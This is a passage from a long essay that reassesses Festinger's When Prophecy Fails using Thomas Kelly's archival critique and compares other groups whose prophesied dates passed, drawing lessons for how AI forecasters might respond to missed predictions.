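The theory predicts that recruiting increases after a prophecy fails, so the psychologists' case depended on the group having done little of it before. They wrote that the group recruited only briefly, through two press releases and a few talks in August and September 1954, and then became secretive. Thomas Kelly, an independent researcher with a doctorate in political science, became suspicious when he read the book out of personal interest. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he recalls that one chapter described a group that rarely recruited, and the next introduced a publisher who the members hoped would print their teachings.

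Kelly's paper came out in November 2025 as part of the journal's 2026 volume. He compared the book with UFO magazines of the 1950s and with Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a newly unsealed box of research notes, transcripts and telephone logs. Kelly concluded that the group had been trying to attract followers since the spring.

In April 1954 Martin recorded a message in which an alien called Elder Brother told her to look for "little fishes", apparently meaning converts. In May the magazine *Roundhouse* published an article by Charles Laughead about a friend, almost certainly Martin, whom the aliens had instructed to gather people and tell them about the saucers. In August Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers about the coming flood. *Roundhouse* printed this announcement in September, although the psychologists wrote that apparently none of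 the recipients had, and it printed a second letter in October. In the first letter Laughead also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Lillian had the job of sending copies of the messages to every flying saucer club in the United States that the couple could reach.

Martin also talked to local schoolchildren. Parents' groups objected, and she complained that the police were following her because of her work with high school students. The observers noted that she then described her job until the cataclysm as gathering recruits, although they admitted that her own word was closer to "initiates". Chicago magazine reports that she faced charges of contributing to the delinquency of minors because some children who had talked to her about space travel had trouble sleeping afterward. Festinger and Schachter themselves watched Laughead and others spend a long time with a group of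 visiting teenage boys. Laughead told the boys that only 144,000 people would be saved and added, "that's pretty select, isn't it?"

The letters and the planned book are stronger evidence than the researchers' notes from December 18 and 19, because they date from months earlier. On December 18 Riecken wrote of "a great deal of proselytizing", and the next day the researchers noticed Martin assigning callers to her lieutenants. But Captain Video's saucer had failed to land on the 17th, so a defender of the theory could treat those notes as evidence of what people do after a disappointment. At the time, Riecken attributed the proselytizing to newspaper publicity, which would mean that more people were hearing about the group and coming to the house.

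Kelly also compares two men who turned up at Martin's house. The psychologists described both visits in their book, about forty pages apart.

| | Early December | December 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | A salesman of cemetery lots | A sergeant in the US Air Force |
| Why he came | To make a sale | He had telephoned for an appointment |
| Who talked to him | Martin and a follower | Martin, with one of the psychologists present |
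| How long they spent | Over an hour | Over an hour and a half |
| How it ended | He promised to return for more instruction but apparently never did | Martin told him to go home, meditate, pray and wait |
| How the psychologists treated the visit | As part of a period with little recruiting | As an illustration of the time and energy going into recruiting |

The sergeant got perhaps half an hour more than the salesman. But the sergeant had asked to come, while the salesman had no interest in spacemen until Martin invited him in. If either visit shows a group pressing its beliefs on outsiders, it is surely the salesman's.

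None of this proves that recruiting stayed level after December 21. The group's attitude to the press did change overnight, and Kelly has to explain that. He suggests that before the date, the members were busy preparing to leave the planet and had little reason to talk to newspapers that mocked them. When the departure didn't happen, the mockery continued and they wanted to tell their side. This seems at least as plausible as a hidden need for converts, but both explanations could be true, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed.

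The burst of publicity was short, whatever its cause. Marsh Ray, a paid observer who first visited the house on Christmas Day, wrote that he saw no recruiting. He found people without a leader who were waiting for a sign and hoped he might be it.

### Brother Henry

In their book, Festinger, Riecken and Schachter admitted that their presence had probably affected the group somewhat but maintained that they had stayed as passive as they could. Their notes describe a far less passive role. At a meeting in November, the followers sat meditating to music until Riecken, "the man from Minneapolis", arrived. Martin introduced him as Brother Henry, a title she had given nobody else, and asked whether he had a message for them. Later that evening Bertha, a follower who also channeled messages, panicked during one of her trances and begged him to pray for her.

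Riecken knew what this meant. In early December he wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any kind of message. He told Bertha that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods, which greatly impressed her. On December 19 Martin wrote him a message from the aliens that called him God's favorite son. (Kelly found the faded handwriting so hard to read that he used ChatGPT to transcribe it, so the exact wording may be unreliable.)

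Other observers also gave the group what seemed to be supernatural evidence. Liz Williams, who joined in East Lansing, made up a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. When she saw how much this impressed people, she emphasized the flood more. Martin took the sudden arrival of Williams and another observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams also performed fake automatic writing for a member she privately hated.

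Riecken then helped bring about the two scenes that best fit the theory. When no spaceman came on the night of December 20, Martin produced a message explaining why. Riecken ridiculed it ("pretty dense all right"), pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out. Martin stayed inside, where she wept and talked about black beasts that breathed germs into people. Charles Laughead followed Riecken outside, where Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and needed help.

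Laughead responded with a long speech, saying he had given up just about everything and cut every bridge. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Riecken thanked him, went back into the house looking ecstatic, and announced that all his doubts were gone. Martin "brightened up fantastically," Festinger noted, and started writing the Christmas message.

Laughead's speech could almost be a summary of Festinger's theory, and Riecken took it as confirmation. But Laughead was trying to reassure a man the group revered, and most people in that position would sound more certain than they felt. Laughead had just admitted that he had had doubts in previous months. He also told Riecken that he would keep his faith even if the group had to tell the press the next day that it had been wrong, so he was already prepared to give up the prediction.

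Kelly goes too far when he writes that Riecken drove all of this. Martin had already tried to explain the failure before Riecken walked out, and she might well have tried again without him. Kelly writes in the abstract that Riecken admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but in the notes Kelly quotes, Riecken used the word more narrowly, for "quite a scene" inside the house. Still, nobody knows what the members would have believed by Christmas if Brother Henry had kept telling them that the prophecy was false.

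In January, Riecken told the group that he was the "earthly verifier", whose task was to compare the members' accounts with what the Space Brothers already knew. This got him his closing interviews and access to a box of Martin's sealed prophecies. In the book, a believer called Mark has this box and wants some of his own papers out of it, but he won't break the seal to get them. The psychologists offered this as an example of belief surviving failure. According to the notes, Riecken had put a magical "Seal of Protection" on the box himself and given it to Don Salzman, a paid observer. If Kelly has matched the two accounts correctly, the psychologists seem to have made up the story about Mark. This is the best support for his charge that they misled their readers on purpose, because an honest observer could have misjudged how much the group recruited but could hardly have made up this story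 by mistake.

The observers also interfered with an inquiry into the welfare of the Laugheads' children. Charles's sister had become worried about the children, and a university psychologist visited the home. Williams, who was helping to look after them, revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop investigating. A university administrator later had the psychologist drop the case. A writer for Discover found Martin's group naive and rather charming, and thought the investigators were the least savory thing about it.

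### What the members believed afterward

Kelly and Festinger's team both report that Martin's group dissolved, but Festinger's team blamed the police and the courts, while Kelly blames the failed prophecy. But Kelly also cites a historian of the UFO movement who found that local saucer groups often lasted only a few months because of personality conflicts and resentment over status, so Martin's group might have broken up by the summer of 1955 even if she had never predicted a flood.

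Most of the evidence that Martin recanted comes from public sources, not from the unsealed box. In 1955 she told Gray Barker, editor of the UFO magazine *The Saucerian*, that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead suggested to Barker that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, citing the New Testament.

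Martin retreated by claiming that she had never expected a physical saucer, but she avoided admitting that she had been wrong. She had presumably expected one, since she repeatedly sent her followers into the backyard to board a saucer. The Debrief likewise describes her change of position as more nuanced than a simple admission of error. The change also took longer than Kelly suggests by writing that it happened "immediately". Martin waited for the spacemen again on Christmas Eve, and while hiding from the police after Christmas she still insisted that aliens had been in the crowd that night.

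Martin was also apparently still prophesying floods and the rescue of the faithful more than thirty years after her flood failed to arrive, but without giving a date. The religion scholar J. Gordon Melton opens *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* with a message signed "Mrs. Keech, 1985", the name the psychologists had invented to protect Martin's identity. The message warns of fires, great winds and floods like "raging torrents", and promises that no harm will come to servants who obey.

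Kelly's claim holds in a narrower form. Martin gave up the December 21 prophecy and the Christmas message that excused its failure, but she kept believing in the aliens. She renamed herself Sister Thedra and acquired new students in California and the Southwest, who would probably have believed anything she told them about 1954. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, yet Kelly reports that the volumes contain no defense of either the prophecy or the message.

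The Laugheads fit Kelly's argument less well. He found no record that either of them recanted. In February 1955 Lillian published an article about symbols in alien footprints. It didn't mention the flood, even though the magazine's editor had introduced her by her connection to Martin, which suggests that she had lost interest in defending the prophecy. But in May the couple and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence because the new prediction came from a different psychic, Neva Dell Hunter, who was a friendly rival of Martin's.

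Kelly counts belief as surviving disconfirmation only if it is belief in Martin's own prophecy or in her explanation for its failure. His reason is that Festinger and his colleagues treated the failure of 1844 as evidence against the Millerites, not against Christianity as a whole, so they could hardly count a general belief in flying saucers as a refusal to accept the evidence about December 21. That is consistent, but it leaves out that within five months of a failed saucer pickup that lost Charles his job, the Laugheads were waiting for the next one. This looks a lot like rescheduling, with a new prophet as well as a new date. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the failure. Martin and the Laugheads later studied alien messages in Latin America with another occult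 writer.

Much less is known about everyone else. Festinger and his colleagues reported that one woman, Edna, was still writing to Martin for messages in January. Others gave Martin money for her escape and living expenses, but Ray noted that the money was not for the cause. One young follower told him that the younger people felt let down because they had wanted action and nothing had happened. Decades later, Martin's students said they were too young to know much about the events of the early 1950s, which suggests nobody from the original circle was still around to tell them. Kelly infers that all the 1954 followers stopped believing. He may be right, but he doesn't know who most of them were, and some could have left Martin while keeping some of the beliefs she taught them.

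### The reply from dissonance researchers

Kelly's paper led to a *New Yorker* article that asked whether cognitive dissonance is real. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study it, answered in a column, QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They object that critics are judging the theory by one old field study that used highly subjective methods, when thousands of later experiments support it. They also point out that Festinger and his colleagues never predicted that belief would always intensify after a failure or that the effect would last forever. The five conditions specified when it would occur.

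The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on the Dorothy Martin case, and the experiments on dissonance have to be judged on their own merits. Gulyas, who has long had concerns about the researchers' infiltration of Martin's group, thinks Kelly overestimates the damage to the concept.

This defense doesn't help the book much, though, because the book describes the faith of the three central believers as lasting and uses the case to help explain movements that went on for years or centuries. If the effect can wear off within days, it explains very little about the survival of Christianity, and it would be of little use to a critic who expects AI forecasters to go on believing for years after their dates pass.

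Festinger later described the group in stronger terms than he and his colleagues had used in 1956. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), he wrote of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages. He said that skepticism was rare and that the group's conviction did not seem to waver after the failure, "at least on the surface". The book leaves out Manya and the eighteen people in East Lansing who could hardly be called members. Perhaps he meant only the inner circle, but someone who had read only the 1957 book could not have known that anyone had walked out.

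### What one infiltrated group can show

Even if Martin's followers had kept their faith for twenty years, the study would have been a poor test of the theory. At times the psychologists and their paid observers made up about a third of the membership. The theory's fifth condition is that believers have social support, and the researchers supplied much of it themselves, first through Williams's dream and later through Brother Henry's public return to faith, whereas the Millerites had no such help.

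Reporters also complicated the evidence by demanding explanations from the members and ridiculing them when they gave any. People who tell a hostile newspaper that their prophecy was right may believe it, or may just be trying to save face. Festinger's theory is about what people believe, but the evidence for the days after December 21 is mostly what members said to reporters or to researchers posing as emissaries from space.

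The case does support the modest conclusion, which Kelly concedes, that people who have made large sacrifices for a prediction will sometimes accept a new explanation for its failure instead of admitting they were wrong, at least for a few days. This isn't very surprising, since political parties can react similarly when they lose elections. We also can't tell from this case how often believers react this way or how long the reaction usually lasts.

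One group can't answer those questions, however honestly the researchers observe it. The psychologists came across Martin by chance, in a newspaper, and had no second group to compare with hers. Kelly's version of events has the same limit, so a forecaster can't use the group's collapse to prove that believers normally come to their senses, any more than a critic can use the group to prove that AI forecasters will double down. Kelly argues separately, from a review of other groups, that failed prophecies are often fatal to religious movements, and that argument needs its own evidence.

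Martin's later behavior is probably more relevant to AI than the Christmas message. She stopped insisting on December 21 and continued to prophesy, but she no longer gave dates, so no passing day could prove her wrong. A forecaster who missed a date and then refused to name another, while warning as urgently as before, would resemble her much more than one who published new probabilities.

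## What happened to other groups whose dates passed

Dorothy Martin's group was one of many that named a date and saw it pass. Researchers have since studied others, in some cases to check the finding in *When Prophecy Fails*. The main questions about each group are whether it survived, whether its members still believed, and whether they recruited more than before. The answers often differ for the same group. A group can survive after its members lose interest in the prophecy, and a believer can keep some of the faith after the group has gone, as Martin kept her belief in the aliens.

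### Two groups in fallout shelters

In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the study. They observed a Pentecostal group in the United States whose leader, "Mrs. Shepard", made prophecies that seemed to foretell a nuclear war. According to Melton, the members expected a bomb to hit the nearest city, so they built shelters fifty miles away. They believed that a third of the world would die and that they would emerge with miraculous healing powers and convert the survivors. On July 4 about 135 people went underground, where they stayed for 42 days.

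A few hours after they came out, they gathered in their church. Mrs. Shepard asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!" Members testified that the stay had strengthened their faith. They then reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. Reporters had watched the group throughout, so it had a ready audience, but it made no extra effort to win converts. Hardyck and Braden suggested that the members didn't need converts because they gave each other strong support and met little ridicule.

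Kelly counts the study as one that found neither lasting conviction nor more recruiting. That fits Melton's account on recruiting but not on conviction, which he describes as holding up rather well. But the evidence for conviction is mostly what people said in front of their leader soon after six weeks in a shelter, and it doesn't show what they believed a year later.

The sociologist Robert Balch had much better evidence, because he stayed with his group for years. He studied the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a small sect in Missoula, Montana, that had split from the mainstream Baha'i faith. Their leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that a nuclear war would begin on April 29, 1980, and kill a third of humanity in its first hour. Balch and two students spent that night in the sect's shelters. He and two colleagues published the results in 1983.

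Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues returned to the sect in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (1997) and judged that in 1980 it had clearly met all five conditions set by Festinger's team. The prediction was specific to the minute. Members had built and stocked shelters, written pamphlets and books to prove the date, and handed out thousands of leaflets urging the people of Missoula to prepare.

At the first meeting after the date, Jensen told his followers to teach as they never had before. He had brought a large box of books for them to distribute, and nobody took one. Recruiting stopped, attendance at meetings fell steeply, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. Yet no one left the sect for six months, and those who left later usually blamed doctrinal disputes or quarrels with other members. Those who stayed said that the prophecy had been a test, and that they had neglected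 the rest of their religion by focusing on it too much. The sect survived and many members still believed in Jensen, but they stopped recruiting, whereas Festinger had predicted that they would recruit more.

### What repeated failure did

Jensen and his assistant Neal Chase made nineteen more predictions by 1995. Jensen next predicted that Halley's comet would go into orbit around the earth in 1986, break up and pelt the planet with debris. His followers talked about the comet at almost every meeting but made hardly any preparations, and some said beforehand that Jensen might be wrong because he was "only a man". They went to work as usual the morning after the predicted date.

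In the 1990s Chase took over the date-setting and mostly predicted that terrorists would destroy New York with a nuclear bomb. By then one of Jensen's most loyal supporters was telling potential recruits not to take the dates seriously. Members spent their time on a television show, a choir and a twelve-person council. The council was set up to prepare for a world government, but it argued at length over administrative details. In 1996 Balch and colleagues found only one member who still cared much about the predictions, and he said he would leave if the war hadn't come by 2000.

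The two leaders reacted differently from their followers. After each failure they sent out press releases, some to the Vatican and the United Nations, insisting that they had been right. In October 1994, after many failed predictions, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record!" Balch and colleagues concluded that the leaders, but not their followers, behaved largely as Festinger's theory predicts.

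The sect's press releases gave the misleading impression that it was full of people whose belief grew stronger when a prophecy failed. Observers could make the same mistake with AI, since a chief executive's public statements are poor evidence of what the company's researchers believe. Even Jensen and Chase adjusted somewhat. They went from predicting global catastrophes to predicting local ones, asked less of their followers, and from 1993 hedged before a date as well as after it. They never admitted that their method was at fault, but they acted as if they trusted it less.

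Kelly correctly reports that the 1980 failure reduced the sect's size, conviction and enthusiasm. But the sect was still meeting sixteen years and nineteen failed prophecies later, with fewer than a hundred members.

### Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

The Jehovah's Witnesses provide the best figures, because every active member (a "publisher", in their terminology) reports how many hours they spend preaching. The movement's founder, Charles Taze Russell, expected Armageddon in 1914 and then in 1918, and his successor named 1920, 1925 and 1940.

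In the late 1960s many Jehovah's Witnesses began to believe that the end would come in 1975, when they thought human history would be six thousand years old. The leadership never made this official doctrine, but JWfacts' *1975*, a page on a website critical of the movement, collects passages from Witness publications that strongly implied it. In 1980 the movement admitted in its magazine that "considerable expectation was aroused".

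*Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997) gives good reasons to trust the movement's statistics. The statistics include bad years, hostile former members accept them, and their member counts are lower than the number of people who call themselves Witnesses in censuses and surveys. The yearly figures below come from JWfacts, and the last column divides hours by members.

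| Year | Active members (average) | Baptisms | Preaching hours | Hours per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1,657,000 | 194,000 | 300 million | 181 |
| 1974 | 1,881,000 | 298,000 | 371 million | 197 |
| 1975 | 2,062,000 | 295,000 | 382 million | 185 |
| 1976 | 2,139,000 | 183,000 | 342 million | 160 |
| 1977 | 2,117,000 | 115,000 | 302 million | 143 |
| 1978 | 2,087,000 | 88,000 | 290 million | 139 |
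| 1979 | 2,097,000 | 106,000 | 300 million | 143 |

Jehovah's Witnesses preached less after their 1975 date passed, which is evidence against the idea that failed prophecy makes people preach harder. Preaching hours per member fell by a quarter in three years, and baptisms fell by 70%. The recruiting boom came before the date. Christianity Today observed that baptisms had risen sharply after each announcement of doom. This pattern suggests that an approaching deadline attracts converts and a missed one repels them.

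Membership fell by only about 2% from its peak. Subtracting each year's growth from its baptisms gives a rough count of the people who died, left or stopped preaching. They made up about 6% of the membership a year from 1972 to 1975, and a little over 5% a year from 1976 to 1979. So the rate of loss did not rise after 1975. Most existing members stayed but preached less, and far fewer new ones joined. The figures don't measure how many of those who stayed had private doubts, and leaving is hard for a Witness because members are not allowed any contact with people who have left.

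In its own history, Watchtower says that disappointment over 1975 "perhaps" caused part of the decline, but that there were also other influences. It is hard to think of another influence that would have reduced baptisms so sharply in 1976.

According to Kelly, two other studies of the Witnesses similarly found that failed prophecies reduced recruiting. Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 study covered the movement's earlier dates, and Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study covered Dutch Witnesses after 1975.

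But the movement recovered. By Stark and Iannaccone's count, membership grew by 49% in the five years to 1975, by 5% in the next five, and by 33% in the five after that. They say it recovered because most members in the 1990s had been very young in 1975 or had not yet joined. An organization can therefore survive a failed prophecy by replacing the people who were disappointed, and its later size is weak evidence of whether those people kept their faith. The leadership has also become more careful. In November 1995 it reinterpreted a teaching about the world's last generation, removing any limit on how long the end might take.

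### The Millerites and Harold Camping

Two other American preachers, William Miller and Harold Camping, each had a second date when the first one failed. Miller, whose followers Festinger's team had used as an example, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. When the predicted period ended in the spring of 1844, some of his followers settled on October 22 of that year. According to Christianity Today (1999), the excitement revived until more people than ever seemed to expect the end. Of these cases, this one best supports the idea that failure increases fervor, although the revival depended on a new date only months away.

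Nothing similar followed the failure in October, which became known as the Great Disappointment. Christianity Today reports that most of Miller's followers were completely disillusioned. Melton writes that most of the estimated 50,000 followers were not ready to give up their belief that Christ would come soon. Both accounts could be partly right, since a follower could stop trusting Miller's arithmetic and still expect the Second Coming. Miller confessed his error. Others named new dates, including one in 1854, but each attracted fewer people than the last.

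The remaining believers also disagreed about recruiting. According to Reachout Trust, an evangelical group, one faction kept preaching and setting dates. Another taught that the opportunity for repentance had ended on October 22, so it stopped trying to convert unbelievers. The second group included the founders of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

Festinger's team wrote that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that several million present-day Millerites "were not informed of this fact". But the Seventh-day Adventists had only about 3,500 members when they organized as a church in 1863, and most of the growth came from people who had not been disappointed in 1844.

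Harold Camping ran Family Radio, a network of Christian stations based in Oakland, California. He had suggested that Christ might return in 1994. He then predicted that God would take the saved up to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that everyone else would suffer until the world ended on October 21. The Journalist's Resource reports that many followers sold their possessions and spent months on the cause. An experiment in which economists offered some of them money suggests that they believed the prediction.

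As May 21 passed, believers' explanations kept changing. The NZ Herald quotes one who pointed out on an online forum that it was still May 21 in American Samoa. By the next morning, others were suggesting that God had hidden the true meaning of the date. Camping then announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place in May and that all the physical destruction would come on October 21, but that day also passed without it.

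In March 2012 Camping wrote to his listeners that setting a date had been sinful. He conceded that his critics had been right to quote the Bible's statement that no one knows the day or the hour, and he promised not to look for another date. He died the following year. Camping had used two of the standard excuses, but he retracted the prediction completely within ten months of the original date. People who cite him as an example of refusing to face facts usually leave out the retraction.

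Family Radio survived but had to sell its largest stations. A year later, many of Camping's followers were still in emotional and financial distress, and some were angry with him. The journalist Tom Bartlett, who interviewed believers before May 21 and again afterward, found that some had revised their memories. One young engineer insisted that he had never claimed to be certain, and seemed surprised when Bartlett read him the transcript of their earlier conversation. Any forecaster could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to check old predictions against the written record.

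### How groups explain the failure

In 1972 Zygmunt described three ways groups adapt. They can admit an error in the date, blame a person or force for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true in a way outsiders can't see. Melton called the last of these spiritualization and thought it was the usual long-term solution. The sociologist Lorne Dawson's 1999 review of the literature has a similar list, but also includes groups explaining the failure as a test of faith.

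The clearest example of spiritualization comes from Port Gibson, New York, where a group of Millerites waited in a barn through the night of October 22, 1844. They pictured Christ as a high priest who would come out of a temple in heaven and descend to earth. Afterward, their leader, Hiram Edson, set out to comfort other believers. On the way, he decided that Christ had instead entered the temple's inner room that day to begin work there. If so, Miller's date was correct, but nobody on earth could have seen the event.

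Thirty years earlier, the English prophet Joanna Southcott had announced at the age of 64 that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no baby appeared, and she died soon afterward. Her follower George Turner said that Shiloh had gone directly from the womb to heaven. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820, which ruined his credibility when it didn't. The man who displaced him said that Shiloh would come after a period of testing of indefinite length, and his successors were still waiting when Melton wrote in 1985.

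Neal Chase in Montana blamed a miscalculation when his prediction of a nuclear explosion in New York in November 1992 failed. Three months after that date, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with conventional explosives. Chase found a verse in the Book of Daniel about lives being prolonged "for a season and a time", decided that a season was three months, and announced that he had predicted the bombing to the second. Jensen preferred to call failures tests, and by the 1990s he was describing the shelters of 1980 as "God's fire drill".

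Rescheduling is the easiest excuse to understand, but groups find it the hardest one to keep using, as the Millerites' shrinking numbers show. Melton argues that claiming the event happened spiritually does a group less harm in the long run, because the group admits only to having misunderstood the prophecy and has no new date that could prove it wrong.

Some of these excuses have possible counterparts in AI. If a forecaster's date passed and they then announced that AGI had arrived under a looser definition than their original one, that would be quite close to Edson's claim about the temple. Blaming a miscalculation is different, because forecasters do miscalculate. Chase's correction was worthless because he looked for the missing three months only after the bomb went off, and he would presumably have found a verse to explain a gap of five months too. A forecaster who finds an error in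 a model can show the corrected calculation and say what it implies about other dates.

### Do groups usually survive?

For decades most scholars of new religions thought that groups tend to survive failed prophecies. Melton wrote that "times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups." He argued that outsiders exaggerate the importance of the prediction because it is the only part of the religion they have heard of. Members also have rituals, friendships and a picture of the universe, and a wrong date need not destroy any of them. Dawson warned against relying on the case of Martin's group, which researchers had infiltrated, and thought that Festinger had overemphasized recruiting, but he agreed that many groups survive.

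Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive a failed prophecy. He attributes this partly to survivorship bias. A religion that lasts for a century leaves buildings, archives and members to interview, while a group that breaks up in a fortnight may leave only a newspaper story, so survivors are overrepresented among the groups that scholars find. He also argues that even in the published case studies, the most common outcome was that the group ended.

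The second argument depends on how one classifies the cases, and Kelly accuses both Melton and Dawson of getting some badly wrong. Melton's article discusses five groups, counting Martin's:

| Group | What it expected | Melton's evidence that it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Southcott's followers | The birth of Shiloh in 1814 | Most stayed, and successor groups existed in 1985 |
| Millerites | Christ's return in 1844 | Adventist churches exist today |
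| Martin's group | A flood in December 1954 | Martin was still a respected figure among UFO believers in 1985 |
| Hardyck and Braden's Pentecostals | A nuclear war | Members' statements after leaving the shelters |
| Universal Link, an international network of spiritualists | A cosmic revelation by Christmas 1967 | Members' writings over the following year |

According to Kelly, two of the five groups disintegrated immediately, one lost a large part of its membership, and the fate of another is impossible to verify. That leaves at most one clear success. The only group he names in this summary is Martin's, one of the two that disintegrated. The table suggests that he has a point about the others too. Melton's evidence for the Pentecostals and Universal Link covers a year at most, which is too short to show that a religion has survived. Universal Link was also scattered across Europe and America,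 so it is hard to say what would count as survival.

In his review, Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, among the survivors, although it was already defunct according to the source he relied on.

Still, "fatal" is too strong. The Witnesses lived through at least half a dozen failed dates, and Jensen's sect through twenty. Kelly's article makes the milder claim that demise was the most common outcome. That claim would mean more if we knew how often small new religions collapse without having predicted anything, as many flying saucer clubs did. To show that failed prophecy causes groups to collapse, researchers would need to compare groups that set dates with similar groups that didn't, and neither side in this dispute has done that.

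Whether a group counts as a survivor also depends on when it is studied. The Catholic Apostolic Church, founded in England in the 1830s, expected Christ to return between 1838 and 1855. It outlived the prophecy by generations, so a study done in 1860 would have counted it as a survivor. It later died out because, according to Conway Hall, it had made no provision for new clergy after the expected return.

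Kelly also finds that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than groups that depend on one person's revelations. This may be more useful than his overall count, and it fits Melton's argument. A Millerite who gave up on Miller still had the Bible and could remain a Christian among other Christians. Anyone who gave up on Martin's messages had much less to fall back on, unless they found another psychic, as the Laugheads did.

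A community may also survive a missed date for ordinary reasons. Most people who worry about AI don't belong to a group organized around a particular year, and they could reasonably keep worrying after one forecaster's date passed. Whether they should depends on how much of their case rested on that forecast.

Melton, Dawson and Kelly disagree about groups' survival after a failed prophecy, but they agree that groups do not normally respond with a burst of recruiting. Ordinary members in these studies recruited at the same rate as before, recruited less, or stopped, except during the Millerites' revival in 1844, which was fueled by a new date.

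### Paul Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*

Critics of AI forecasts also use secular examples. Two of their favorites come from the environmental movement, and they turned out quite differently.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. In 1971, before the original deadline had arrived, a revised edition extended the period of starvation into the 1980s.

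The famines of the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, were terrible, but they killed millions of people at most, and the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich had doubted that India could feed itself by 1971, if ever, but new varieties of wheat and better irrigation roughly doubled its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972. He had also said that no crash program could work, so his forecast can't be defended by saying that his warning helped prevent the disaster, as the repairs before 2000 may have done with the Year 2000 bug.

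Ehrlich did agree to one clear test. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals, worth $1,000 in total, and the loser would pay the change in their inflation-adjusted price after ten years. All five fell in price, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. He kept his wider views and maintained that metal prices were a poor measure of the state of the planet. He may also have had bad luck, since economists who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods of the twentieth century found that he would have won most of the time.

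In a 2009 essay about *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had written the book with him, admitted that they had underestimated how quickly the new crops would spread. But they thought the book's most serious flaw was probably that it had been "much too optimistic about the future", and they pointed to newer dangers such as climate change. They also regretted including fictional scenarios, because critics quoted these as predictions even though the book had called them possibilities. *AI 2027*, which is also written as a scenario, may be open to the same misreading. But the Ehrlichs' claim about hundreds of millions of deaths was a direct statement on the first page, and it was wrong.

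This is close to doubling down, except that the Ehrlichs cited new evidence. Like Martin, they dropped the dates but described the danger as just as great. Zero Population Growth, an organization that Paul Ehrlich helped found in 1968, still exists under the name Population Connection.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a much weaker example of a failed prophecy, because its forecast period doesn't end until 2072. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden, uncontrollable decline. In the model's standard run, the collapse comes in the twenty-first century.

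The claim that the book has already failed usually relies on a single table, which estimated how long various resources would last. One column gave gold 9 years and oil 20, so both should have run out by 1992. But that column assumed that consumption would keep growing exponentially and that nobody would find any more of either. The next column assumed reserves five times as large, and gave oil 50 years. The authors were illustrating how fast exponential growth uses things up, and critics have read one of their assumptions as a forecast. (Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, and there is still plenty of oil, so even the more generous column doesn't make a good forecast.)

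The 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth* said that humanity had already gone beyond the planet's limits, and by 2004 its authors described themselves as more pessimistic than they had been in 1972. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with the model and found that the world had stayed fairly close to its standard run. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because population and industry were still growing at that point in the standard run, so a forecast of endless growth would have matched the data too. The two forecasts differ only once the standard run's curves turn down.

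Critics also chose these examples because they are famous for being wrong, which biases the sample toward failures. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Eleven years later British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. These critics don't compare AI forecasters to Molina and Rowland, although the two chemists also gave a scientific warning of a global catastrophe, in the same decade for which Ehrlich predicted famines.

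## Experiments on dissonance and surveys of expert forecasters

Religious groups differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one recovered from a failed prophecy and another fell apart. Experiments and surveys are much better controlled, but the people in them have rarely staked anything on a prediction that the world would end. Laboratory work on cognitive dissonance is by far the most famous evidence of this kind, but the least relevant to missed forecasts. Studies of political experts, who have made many wrong forecasts and had to explain them, are more useful for judging AI forecasters.

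### Paying people to lie

Three years after *When Prophecy Fails*, Leon Festinger published the experiment that made dissonance a standard topic in psychology courses. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), 71 male students at Stanford University did two very dull tasks. Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with twelve spools, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter held a stopwatch and took notes so that the tasks would look like the real experiment.

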